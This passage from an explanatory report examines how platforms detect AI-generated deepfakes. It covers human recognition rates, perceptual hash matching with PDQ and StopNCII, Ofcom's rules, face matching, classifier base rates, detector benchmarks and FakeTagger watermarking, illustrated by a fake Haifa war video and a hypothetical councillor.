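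Weeks after the post, the Board found several other versions of the video and screenshots from it on Meta's platforms, all without labels. Similar posts had appeared on X. Even if a fact-checker had rated one version, Facebook would have applied the rating only to identical and nearly identical copies. The Board suspected that the added text had made this copy too different for the rating to apply.

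Other fakes from the war spread in a similar way. Factly (2025), an Indian fact-checking site, traced a set of supposed war videos to TikTok creators who regularly posted AI-made war footage. Other users then shared the videos as real. The German broadcaster DW found a TikTok video of supposedly destroyed Iranian sites with over 660,000 views, from an account that often made AI clips about the news. Re-uploading a video separates it from the creator's other TikTok posts, which could have made a viewer suspicious.

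Google's video generator Veo put a visible mark on a fake video of a damaged building, but people shared a version with the mark cropped out, according to AAP's *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict*.

The Oversight Board cites a BBC report that three AI videos of the war drew more than 100 million views between them, a larger audience than one would expect from the Canadian figures. One likely reason is that people wanted pictures and had few reliable ones, especially during internet blackouts. An average over a whole election can therefore be a poor guide to how many people see deepfakes in the first days of a war.

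### How well people recognise deepfakes

The commenters who recognised the Haifa video as fake may have been better at spotting fakes than most people. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, asked an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to judge short clips without sound. Some clips showed real people speaking to a camera or an audience, and others came from seven recent video generators. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the new fakes. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two other collections, which were largely face swaps and animated faces.

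The volunteers did somewhat better than chance, even though they identified only 52.6% of the fakes. People guessing at random would call real and fake clips "fake" equally often, but the volunteers called only 24.0% of the real clips "fake". The average of their accuracy on real clips and their accuracy on fakes was about 64%.

The volunteers could not distinguish real videos from those LTX 2.3 generated from the first frame of a real video. They recognised only 25.2% of these as fake, about as often as they wrongly called a real clip fake. When LTX 2.3 worked from a text description alone, they recognised 45.4%. Starting from a real frame also made the fakes harder to spot with a second generator, but not with a third. This is a problem for someone like Haldane, whose public photos can serve as the first frame.

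Five-second clips without sound give viewers few clues, so longer ones might be easier to judge. But the volunteers were looking for fakes, and people scrolling through a feed usually are not.

Results for other media are also poor:

- **Scenes without a speaker.** In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips of historical scenes, films and nature, half of them AI-generated. They were right 60% of the time and often took real nature footage for AI.
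- **Faces.** *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake face images. Many of them found that people without training did little better than chance.
- **Voices.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to detect than sound or text alone.

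In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) showed about 1,100 Americans real and fake images of many kinds. Half of the fakes had gone viral. Participants without training recognised 61.3% of the fakes and 84.0% of the real photographs. A short lesson with example pictures raised recognition of fakes to 74.3%. Two weeks later, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, though it lasted in a smaller repeat of the experiment.

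In a real feed, where most pictures are genuine, even these scores would lead to many false alarms. If 79 of 1,000 images were AI-generated, the same share as on X during the Canadian election, people as accurate as the untrained group would suspect 48 of the fakes. They would also suspect about 148 of the 921 genuine images, so about three-quarters of the images they suspected would be genuine.

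Doubt about real pictures helps anyone who wants to deny what they show. The Oversight Board observed that during the 2026 crises in Iran and Venezuela, people claimed that fakes were authentic and that authentic material was fake.

### Belief and sharing

View counts do not measure how many people believed what they saw. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 fact-checks that the British charity Full Fact published from January 2025 to March 2026. All concerned material that might have involved AI, though the fact-checkers were certain that it did in only 33 cases. The researchers judged that 94 of the items were substantially misleading, but that 66 had little or no potential to cause a specific harm. They reached the latter judgment for 24 of those 66 because there was evidence that too few people believed the claim. Fact-checkers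 choose what to check, so these proportions may not hold for AI fakes in general.

People also share pictures they think are fake, though less often than fakes they take for real. Geissler and colleagues asked participants whether they would share each image on social media. In the untrained group, people would have shared 25.0% of the fakes they took for real and 14.7% of those they recognised as fake. In the repeat, the figures were 16.4% and 5.8%. The researchers did not ask for reasons, but some people may have found the picture funny or wanted to warn others.

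These figures allow a rough estimate of what better recognition could achieve. The untrained group recognised 61.3% of the fakes, so its overall sharing rate for fakes was:

0.613 × 14.7% + 0.387 × 25.0% ≈ 18.7%

Nearly half of this sharing came from people who had recognised the picture as fake. If everyone recognised every fake and shared at the same rate as those people, the total would fall by about a fifth, from 18.7% to 14.7%. The same calculation for the repeat gives a fall of more than a third. Both estimates assume that people who learn that a picture is fake would behave like those who noticed it themselves. They also rely on what people say they would share, which may differ from what they do share.

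## Matching uploads against known fakes and known faces

Once somebody has identified a picture as a harmful fake, a platform can look for copies by comparing every upload with a list of known files, without having to judge each copy again. The simplest tool for this is a cryptographic hash such as MD5, a short code computed from a file's data. Identical files have the same code, but changing a single bit produces a completely different one, so a copy saved in another format won't match. Perceptual hashes avoid this problem because they describe how a picture looks.

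### How a perceptual hash works

A simple version has four steps:

1. Convert the picture to shades of grey and shrink it to a coarse grid, which removes fine detail.
2. Find the median brightness, so that half the squares are brighter and half are darker.
3. Write 1 for each brighter square and 0 for each darker one.
4. Count the positions at which this string differs from another picture's string, and accept a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold.

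Suppose the software shrinks the picture of Ruth Haldane taking a bribe to eight squares. The brightness values below are invented and run from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Picture | Brightness of the squares | Bits | Bits that differ from the fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fake | 200, 190, 60, 50, 180, 40, 70, 210 | 11001001 | – |
| Compressed copy | 196, 193, 63, 48, 177, 44, 69, 207 | 11001001 | 0 |
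| Copy with a dark sticker in one corner | 200, 190, 60, 50, 180, 40, 70, 30 | 11001010 | 2 |
| Unrelated photo | 170, 60, 220, 40, 90, 150, 30, 200 | 10100101 | 4 |

The sticker covers only the last square but changes two bits, because it lowers the median from 125 to 65 and the square with a brightness of 70 now counts as bright. With a threshold of 2, the software would count both copies as matches and reject the unrelated photo, which differs in half its bits, as expected by chance.

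Hashes in real use add a discrete cosine transform, which represents the shrunken picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes of light to fine texture. The software then turns the strengths of the broad patterns into bits. *MONET* (2026), which introduces a large image collection, describes a common version that shrinks each picture to 32 × 32 pixels and keeps 64 values, each of which becomes one bit.

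Meta's PDQ keeps 16 × 16 values, so its hashes have 256 bits. Meta, then called Facebook, was already using PDQ to find harmful content when it released the code in 2019, according to the company's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). PDQ's developers recommend accepting a match if 30 or fewer bits differ, according to Dalins, Wilson and Boudry's *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019). PDQ also gives each image a quality score, which helps exclude images too plain for the hash to be useful.

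### Missed copies

Dalins and his co-authors, from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, altered 225,887 images from police investigations and checked whether PDQ still matched them with the originals. Changing the file format almost never prevented a match and adding short text seldom did, but cropping or adding a large opaque logo often did. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, found similar results with 250,000 Flickr photos. Heavy compression changed only a few bits, while cropping or adding a border usually changed far more than the threshold allows, because these edits move the picture relative to the grid and so change nearly every value.

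PDQ's developers did not design it to withstand deliberate evasion. But people also crop pictures for innocent reasons, such as tidying up a screenshot, and PDQ misses those copies too.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested PDQ against a wide range of alterations. With a strict threshold, PDQ found about half of the altered images. The share found on a real platform could differ, because it would depend on how users alter their copies and how many post them unchanged.

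Neural networks trained to recognise copies can do better than simpler hashes. McKeown and Buchanan found that Apple's NeuralHash, which uses such a network, was the least affected by their alterations overall. MONET adds a neural network after the simpler hash to catch large crops and colour changes.

### False matches

If each of PDQ's 256 bits were an independent coin toss, two unrelated pictures would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs and measured an average of 128 and a standard deviation of 8.2. The threshold of 30 is about twelve standard deviations below the average, so two unrelated pictures are extremely unlikely to match by chance.

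Hashes of real pictures do not behave like coin tosses, however, because some pictures share a simple layout. *MONET* shows a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background, whose 64-bit hashes were nearly identical. Longer hashes make such false matches less likely. *A-Tag* (2026), which proposes a way of tagging files, also used a threshold of 30 bits. It found eight matches among some 20 million pairs of supposedly different images, and all eight were duplicates or near-duplicates.

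Twenty million pairs may sound like a lot, but a platform compares each upload with every hash on its list:

expected false matches per upload = number of hashes × false matches per pair

If the list had two million hashes and one in ten million unrelated pairs matched, the platform would get an average of one false match for every five harmless pictures uploaded. Reducing that to one in 10,000 uploads would require a false match rate of one in 20 billion pairs. PDQ may well achieve that for most photos, but a test with 20 million pairs is far too small to confirm it.

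Attackers can also cause errors on purpose. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a review of ways to verify media, notes that they can alter a harmful picture slightly to avoid a match, or a harmless one to produce a match. They may try to add or delete entries on the list. The review therefore recommends that people check matches when the stakes are high.

### First uploads and new fakes

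Matching works only after someone has added the picture to the list of known fakes. When the angry resident posts the bribery picture on Tuesday evening, the platform has nothing to compare it with. If a moderator adds it on Thursday, the platform can block a copy on Friday before anyone sees it. The delay is therefore almost zero for later copies, but for the original it lasts until someone finds and identifies it.

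The resident can also use the school-fair photo again to generate a new picture of Haldane accepting a watch in a restaurant. Her face may look exactly the same, but the hash describes the whole image, most of which has changed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* confirms that perceptual hashes cannot recognise a shared part unless the two files are very similar overall.

A looser threshold would not solve this. In the *Soft Bindings* benchmark, PDQ almost never matched two different photographs of the same product, which is what a platform wants when users post ordinary pictures of Haldane. A threshold loose enough to match the restaurant picture with the bribery picture would also match a great many unrelated pictures.

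Matching is most useful when many people share a few files. Nudify tools weaken it, because an abuser whose upload fails can make another fake.

### StopNCII and Take It Down

Victims of intimate deepfakes can add hashes of the pictures to a shared list themselves. Meta and the British charity SWGfL developed StopNCII (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images), a free service for adults. If the resident made a deepfake nude of Haldane, Haldane could select the picture on her phone through StopNCII's website. Her browser would compute the hash on the phone and send only the hash to StopNCII, which would pass it on to participating companies. When an upload matches, the company reviews it under its own rules and decides whether to remove it.

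According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, people can open a case without giving their name or email address, and they get a case number and PIN to follow or withdraw it. The service accepts deepfakes if they show the person nude or partly nude. It refers anyone who was under 18 in the picture to Take It Down, a similar service run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and separate from the US law of the same name.

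SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that by November 2025 StopNCII was protecting two million images, 97% more than a year earlier, and had supported over 785,000 cases. Its partners included Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky, OnlyFans, Microsoft's Bing and Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. YouTube and Telegram were not listed. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses with help from a UK nonprofit* reports that Google also plans to use StopNCII's hashes.

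The two million figure counts images that victims have submitted, many of which may never have reached a platform. Another service gives an idea of how often matches occur. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps a list of known child sexual abuse images. In 2025, smaller companies compared 12.6 million files with it and found 16,339 confirmed matches, or about one in 770, according to IWF's *Image Intercept*. The rate for intimate images of adults could be quite different.

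StopNCII has several gaps:

- **Copies.** A victim needs a copy of the picture to make a hash. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quotes a woman who knows victims of drug-facilitated rape. They suspect that images of them exist and feel they have to search the internet for them.
- **Video.** StopNCII uses MD5 for videos, so a clip that someone has trimmed or compressed again no longer matches. It advises victims to submit screenshots as well.
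- **Private messages.** The service does not cover encrypted messaging, where a platform cannot compare the files in the same way.
- **Better hashes.** StopNCII never receives the pictures, so it cannot compute new hashes from them if a better method comes along. The design that protects victims' privacy therefore also ties old cases to old technology.

Platforms could fill part of the first gap. SWGfL quotes Meta's head of women's safety as saying Meta would soon share hashes of intimate images it had removed from its own apps. Other companies could then block those images even if the victims had never seen them.

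### Britain's matching rules

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, now expects many services to use hash matching for intimate images, under rules that took effect on 30 September 2026. A company that does not use matching must show that it limits these images equally well by other means, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual revenue (Ofcom, 2026). *Statement: Detecting intimate image abuse* (Ofcom, 2026) recommends a hash list at least as good as StopNCII's, which the regulator expects to "materially reduce" the number of such images on these services.

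It is too early to measure that reduction, but the rules have already changed what some companies do. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) records that, by 26 October, the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII's list. Several others had blocked British visitors instead, which keeps people in Britain from seeing the pictures there but leaves the pictures online for everyone else.

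The rules also address mistakes. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* distinguish verified hashes, which come from images that somebody has already judged abusive, from unverified ones. With StopNCII, only the victim sees the picture beforehand, so someone could submit a harmless photo just to get it taken down. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) therefore advises companies to check more matches by hand if they use unverified hashes or a loose threshold. Ofcom accepts less checking where the system is reliable and review would delay removal.

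### Extending a fact-check to copies

Platforms can use the same technology to apply a fact-check to copies of a post. When a fact-checker rates the post as false, the software finds the copies and the platform gives them the same label or lower place in the feed. One rating can cover thousands of re-uploads if the software recognises them.

Meta's rule covers only near-identical copies, which may be why the fake Haifa video never got a rating. The Oversight Board concluded that a broader rule for very similar videos could have significantly limited the harm, partly because Meta would have shown the copies to fewer people. Meta's matching technology may also have contributed to the problem. When Dalins and colleagues tested the video tool that Meta released alongside PDQ, logos, crops and an added title screen all made it less reliable.

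A broad rule can also flag legitimate posts. A news report that shows the fake with the word "false" across it may match, and the genuine photo may match too if the forger changed only a small part of it. Suppose the resident had really photographed Haldane with the builder and used AI only to add the envelope. The two pictures would have nearly the same hash, so an automatic system could label the real one false. A platform could reduce this risk by labelling very close matches at once and sending looser ones to a fact-checker.

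The American Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove known identical copies, so the meaning of "identical" also matters. If it means the same file, a platform could comply by using MD5, and a copy that had only been compressed would stay online.

### Matching faces

Face matching can find new fakes that a hash of the picture would miss. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. The software compares the faces in an upload with reference pictures of the people it protects. YouTube's likeness detection looks for creators' faces this way, and Meta uses face recognition against adverts that misuse celebrities' faces.

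With Haldane's face on file, such a system could find the bribery picture, the restaurant picture and a face swap onto another body, but it would also find her council portrait and every genuine press photo. A match shows only that she seems to be in the picture, so a person or a classifier still has to decide whether the picture is fake. That decision is easier for adverts, because a film star's face in an advert for an unknown investment scheme is already suspicious.

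A company can collect reference pictures of film stars itself, but less famous people usually have to enrol. The company then needs to check their identity, since a stalker could otherwise enrol a victim's face and use the service to find pictures of her. Enrolling for face matching therefore requires a name and a picture, which StopNCII does not require.

The software also has to analyse the faces of bystanders who never agreed to it, because it can only identify enrolled users by comparing every face with the reference pictures. A company can delete the data on unmatched faces immediately and promise not to use the reference pictures for anything else. Users would still have to trust the company to do both, and people who don't enrol because they distrust it would get no protection.

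## Detecting new fakes with classifiers

A classifier scores how likely a file is to be AI-generated, so it can judge material that nobody has seen before, which file matching cannot do. A platform that ran one on every upload could in principle flag the picture of Ruth Haldane taking a bribe when it is uploaded on Tuesday evening, before any neighbour sees it. In practice, classifiers do much worse on material from social media than in the laboratory. Harmful fakes are also rare among uploads, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

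### How a detector learns

Training a classifier requires many images already labelled as real or fake. Livernoche and colleagues trained the detector for their Canadian election study on more than five million. Most came from their own collection of about three million real images and one million generated ones. They made the generated images from captions of real ones, so both groups showed similar people and scenes. Otherwise the detector might have learned to recognise a subject that happened to be common among the fakes.

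In the usual method, the model gives each training image a score s between 0 and 1, and a formula turns the score into a penalty:

penalty for a fake = −log(s)

penalty for a real image = −log(1 − s)

The penalty is 0.11 for a fake with a score of 0.9 and 2.3 for a fake with a score of 0.1. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next images. Livernoche and colleagues also randomly compressed, cropped and recoloured training images so that the model would rely less on details that disappear when people share a picture.

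The model works out for itself which cues separate the two groups. Early detectors often relied on regular patterns, such as faint checkerboards, that older generators left when they enlarged an image, as Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, explain. Newer generators leave fainter traces. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, therefore built a detector that first computes several views of each picture:

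- **Texture.** Filters remove smooth areas and keep fine detail and edges.
- **Neighbouring pixels.** The program subtracts from each pixel the average of the three-by-three block around it. What remains shows how well its neighbours predict it.
- **Resizing.** The program halves the picture, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original.
- **Colour.** It compares the red, green and blue values.
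- **Frequencies.** A Fourier transform splits the picture into waves, from coarse to fine, and the program measures how strong they are and how they line up.

Leaving out a single filter or the frequency analysis lowered accuracy by five to eight percentage points, so the cues partly complement one another.

### From score to decision

Someone has to choose the score above which a file counts as fake. Livernoche and colleagues chose 0.5. They tested the detector on 1,220 hand-checked images from the same social media data. It correctly classified 99.2% of the 1,057 real images and 77.9% of the 163 fakes, wrongly flagging eight real images and missing 36 fakes. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more fakes.

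A score of 0.9 does not mean that an upload has a 90% chance of being fake. Suppose that a detector learned from equal numbers of real and fake images, and that in this mixture a score of 0.9 correctly meant odds of nine to one. If only 5% of uploads are fake, the odds become:

9 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.47

That is a probability of about 32%.

A threshold that suits one kind of material can also fail on another. On videos from recent commercial generators, the best method in *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) reached an average precision of 95% but an accuracy of only 77%. Average precision depends on how well the scores rank fakes above real videos, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. The method ranked the videos well, so a different threshold would probably have given higher accuracy. To find that threshold, a platform needs a fresh sample of hand-checked uploads.

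Researchers often compare detectors by their AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real file. AUC does not depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### One million posts

The consequences of the Canadian detector's seemingly low error rates depend on how many posts are fake. The table applies those rates to a million posts.

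| | If 5% are fake | If 0.1% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Fakes flagged | 38,950 | 779 |
| Genuine posts flagged | 7,600 | 7,992 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 9% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second column, genuine posts outnumber fakes by 999 to 1, so with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, the detector wrongly flags ten genuine posts for every fake it catches.

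The 5% is close to what the Canadian study found across its three platforms. The 0.1% represents a platform that wants to catch only harmful fakes. In Canada, such fakes drew 0.1% of views on X, although they made up a larger share of posts. The 9% is also optimistic, because it assumes that harmless AI images have already been excluded, and the detector cannot tell them from harmful ones. If the million posts contained 50,000 AI images, of which 1,000 were harmful, the detector would flag 46,550 posts, and fewer than 2% would be harmful.

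Eight false alarms are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.5%, so the 84% figure could be anywhere from 73% to 93%, and the 9% figure anywhere from 5% to 21%.

Whether a flag justifies action depends on the harm each mistake does. Let p be the probability that a flagged post is fake, M the harm of leaving a fake alone and W the harm of acting on a genuine post. Acting does less harm on average if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means:

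p > W ÷ (W + M)

If deleting a genuine post is nine times as harmful as missing a fake, a platform should delete automatically only when p is above 90%. Neither column of the table reaches that. Sending a genuine post to a reviewer does much less harm. If it does a twentieth as much harm as missing a fake, review is worthwhile whenever p is above about 5%, and both columns exceed that. A platform can also use two thresholds, a very high one for automatic action and a lower one for review.

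People often fail to recognise fakes by eye, so reviewers need more than a quick look at the picture. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more reliable procedure. Analysts searched for the original picture or recording, checked whether its source was trustworthy and then looked for signs of AI. When a second person checked a tenth of the files, the two disagreed on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio files and 9% of images, mostly because one of them had marked the file "unknown". At five minutes per post, checking the 46,550 flags this way would take nearly 3,900 hours.

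### From laboratory sets to media found online

One of the large early collections for training and testing detectors came from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2020. Like other collections of that period, it consisted of face manipulations that researchers had made for the purpose. Audio researchers also used laboratory-made sets. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which detectors that were 99% accurate on such a set did no better than guessing on recordings from outside it.

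Chandra and colleagues collected media that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. GenConViT, a video detector, had an average AUC of 0.96 on four older collections, including the one from Facebook's deepfake detection challenge, but only 0.63 on the new videos. Across the freely available detectors they tested, AUC was 45% to 50% lower on the new media than on the older collections.

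The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because commercial detectors helped label some of the recordings. Training GenConViT on part of the new material raised its accuracy to 75%, close to that of the best commercial video detector, so much of the commercial advantage may come from newer training data.

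### Six detectors on images from X

Chrysidis and colleagues tested whether detectors keep up with new generators. They took 10,866 AI-generated images, dated 2023 to 2025, from CONVEX, their collection of X posts with users' notes, and added an equal number of authentic but miscaptioned images, matched by year. They tested three specialised detectors (SPAI, RINE and BFree) and three general vision-language models, all without further training.

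| System | Fakes caught | Authentic images wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| BFree | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

The vision-language models were more accurate overall, but Gemma 3 also raised the most false alarms. At GPT-5-mini's error rates, a platform with a million posts, 5% of them fake, would flag 27,500 fakes and about 143,000 genuine posts, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be fake.

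All six systems caught a smaller share of the newer fakes. RINE caught 74.7% of those from early 2023 but 39.3% of those from late 2025. Over the same period, BFree's rate fell from 70.7% to 41.7%, Gemma 3's from 82.2% to 62.2% and Grok's from 61.1% to 45.7%. False alarms stayed roughly constant, so accuracy fell because the systems missed more fakes. RINE's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 54.0%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

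The true scores may be somewhat higher, because some labels are wrong. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they agreed with 91% of the AI labels and 92% of the miscaptioned labels. But labeling error that stayed constant over time would not explain the decline.

The two kinds of system also fail on different images. All three specialised detectors missed a clean-looking image of the pope with a rainbow flag, but the vision-language models flagged it, perhaps because the scene was implausible. The results were reversed for a fake image of Joe Biden in a more ordinary scene.

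### The best results of 2026

Classifiers' scores on images range from nearly perfect to little better than chance, depending on the test. Gushchin and colleagues ran a competition with images from 42 generators. The winning team, from Ant Group, reached an AUC of 0.997 on undistorted images. It combined six copies of a large image model and trained them on millions of pictures, including many from commercial generators.

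Ding and colleagues tested 15 existing detectors, without retraining them, on a new collection of images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. Most were right about half the time, and several missed almost every fake. The researchers' own detector reached 88.5% accuracy after training on a small part of the collection, but only 68% and 70% on two other recent collections. Retraining therefore helps most with images like those used in training, so a platform would have to keep collecting new ones.

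Zijian Yu and Jun Lan, two members of the winning team, later helped build a test with images that had mostly circulated online as evidence for some claim. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 systems, not including the winning entry, on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. It caught 60.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs, for a balanced accuracy of 79.2% (the average of the shares of fakes and photographs correctly classified). The ten specialised visual detectors averaged 58.0%.

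At least three-quarters of the systems missed 37% of the fakes. Small edits were especially hard to detect. The researchers had the original photograph for 20 of the edited images, and in 17 of these pairs most systems accepted both versions as real. In one pair, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront to make it look as if a fire hazard was gone, and no system told the two versions apart. If the resident had used AI only to add an envelope to a real photo of Haldane with the builder, a detector would probably have missed that too.

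Results for video are worse. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 clips of real events such as wars and disasters and gave the first frame of each to nine video generators. They tested seven specialised detectors, with thresholds set to wrongly flag 5% of real clips. On average, the detectors caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging clips at random at the same rate would catch 5%. The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of about 63%.

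Audio researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it flags as fake. Random guessing gives 50%. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected real and fake speech by 180 public figures from seven platforms, in 14 languages. Most of the 11 detectors they tested were nearly perfect on a standard laboratory set, but all 11 had error rates between 40% and 50% on the new recordings. One detector's error rate rose from 0.15% to 49.4%. The researchers retrained that detector on eight different collections in turn, and the lowest error rate was 27.65%.

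Companies that sell audio detectors cite much better scores. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from one such company, refers to an October 2026 leaderboard on which 13 systems passed 95%. The leaderboard uses different recordings, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

### Compression, cropping and added music

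Platforms compress uploads, and users crop, resize and write on them, which can destroy the faint traces that detectors rely on. In the competition, Gushchin and colleagues also tested images that had gone through one to five distortions, such as blur, noise or compression, some of them harsher than an ordinary upload would cause. The winner's AUC fell only from 0.997 to 0.972, but another team's fell from 0.995 to 0.834. Training on deliberately damaged images helps but does not guarantee success, since most of the other teams had done it as well as the winners.

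The performance of video detectors fell far more when Liang and colleagues simulated sharing on social media. Five configurations of models trained specifically to detect AI video caught 46.0% of the fakes on average before the simulation and 1.4% afterwards.

Cropping out the post or collage around an image can help or hurt detection. Yu and colleagues compared results for 126 such images before and after cropping. The visual detectors caught five percentage points more of the fakes after cropping, because they no longer had to analyse captions and buttons. General models caught almost 13 points fewer. Some of them had relied on a caption that made an implausible claim or on a visible Sora watermark, which anyone re-uploading a fake could also crop out.

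Background music makes fake audio harder for classifiers to detect. In Chandra and colleagues' data, it lowered audio detectors' accuracy by about 18% even after retraining, and the detectors missed many more fakes. Many ordinary videos also have music, so a soundtrack does not make a fake stand out.

### Detectors on the platforms

None of these tests examined the detectors that platforms run on uploads. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits that tested commercial detection tools on real political deepfakes and also found that performance dropped outside the laboratory. But a platform may use a different model, scan only some uploads or choose a different threshold. To calculate a platform's coverage, an outside auditor would need these details and a hand-checked sample of the posts its detector let through.

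The computation that detectors require may limit how many files a platform can check. The runner-up in the image competition was almost as accurate as the winner, but it processed only 2.2 images per second on a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, a million images would take one such processor more than five days. A platform could run a small, fast detector on everything and a larger one on the suspicious files, but the larger one would not check any fakes that the first one missed.

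Genuine footage of wars and disasters deserves particular caution because it can be important evidence and may be wrongly deleted just when people need reliable pictures. Liang and colleagues found that real crisis clips tended to get higher "fake" scores than generated ones in more than a third of the detector-generator combinations they tested. The systems that Yu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged from 1.4% to 49.5% of genuine photographs, depending on the system.

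Missed fakes do harm too, and most of it comes from the few that reach large audiences, so reviewers can start with the flagged posts that are spreading fastest. This would have put the fake Haifa video near the top of the queue. Meta's classifier flagged that video on the day it was posted, but no fact-checker ever rated it. Haldane's picture, with forty comments in a town's community group, would be far down the queue, even though most of her voters might see it in that group.

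## Tags, watermarks and provenance records in the file

A classifier has to judge from the content alone whether AI made a file, which would be unnecessary if every file carried a mark that software could read. A platform or publisher can hide a mark in a real photo before anyone alters it, or an AI tool can add one to the fake it produces. Most tests of marks in real photos have been in the laboratory. AI companies already mark much of what their tools make, but platforms delete or overlook many of these marks.

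### FakeTagger

FakeTagger, which Wang and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021, was an early attempt to cover every step from the original photo to the social media feed. The platform hides a user's ID number in each photo they upload, so Ruth Haldane's school-fair picture carries hers. When the resident uploads his altered version from his own account, the platform reads the hidden number, finds that it belongs to Haldane and raises an alarm. It can then block the upload or flag his account. The platform would detect the fake almost immediately, even if nobody had seen it before.

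The system works in four steps:

1. **Error-correcting code.** A program expands the 30-bit ID to 150 bits, so that software can still work out the ID if some of the bits change.
2. **Encoder.** A neural network stores the 150 bits in the photo by changing its pixels slightly.
3. **Simulated manipulation.** During training, another program alters the tagged photo as a forger would.
4. **Decoder.** A second network reads the bits from the altered photo, and the error-correcting code turns them back into 30.

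Wang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together. In simplified form, the training program tries to minimise:

penalty = λ × (bits read − bits hidden)² + α × (tagged photo − original photo)²

The two terms conflict because a stronger signal is easier to read but also easier to see. The researchers choose λ and α to set the balance.

FakeTagger was tested on portraits of celebrities, and a test counted as a success only if the decoder recovered all 30 bits of the ID correctly. When the training had included the forger's method, the average success rate was 93.8% to 98.7%, depending on the type of manipulation. When the training had used only a generic simulator, it was 87.7% to 91.1%. Two older kinds of digital watermark had failed completely in early trials.

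The extra bits made a large difference. Without them, the recovery rate after face swaps was 84.5% instead of 96.8%. A simple calculation shows why redundancy helps. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, the chance that all 30 survive is:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

Now suppose the encoder stores each bit five times and the decoder takes the majority. A bit is wrong only if at least three copies flip, which happens about one time in 100,000. All 30 bits are decoded correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

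FakeTagger uses a code learned by a neural network instead of plain repetition, and its actual gains were smaller than in this example. One likely reason is that 150 bits are harder to hide than 30. Another is that a face swap damages one region of the picture, so several copies of the same bit may disappear together.

### Untagged photos and innocent copies

FakeTagger can protect only photos uploaded to the platform after tagging began. Haldane's portrait on the council's website would have no tag. If the resident had photographed her himself and uploaded the picture, it would carry his ID, and the platform would not flag a fake he made from it. Pictures generated by a model fine-tuned on Haldane's face are also unlikely to contain a readable tag.

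It would also be a problem if the decoder read an ID from an untagged photo. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, only how often the decoder recovers a real tag. Thirty bits allow about 1.07 billion IDs, so on a platform with a billion users, almost any ID read by mistake would belong to someone. Thirty-five bits allow 34 billion, and a random ID would match a real user on the same platform only about 3% of the time.

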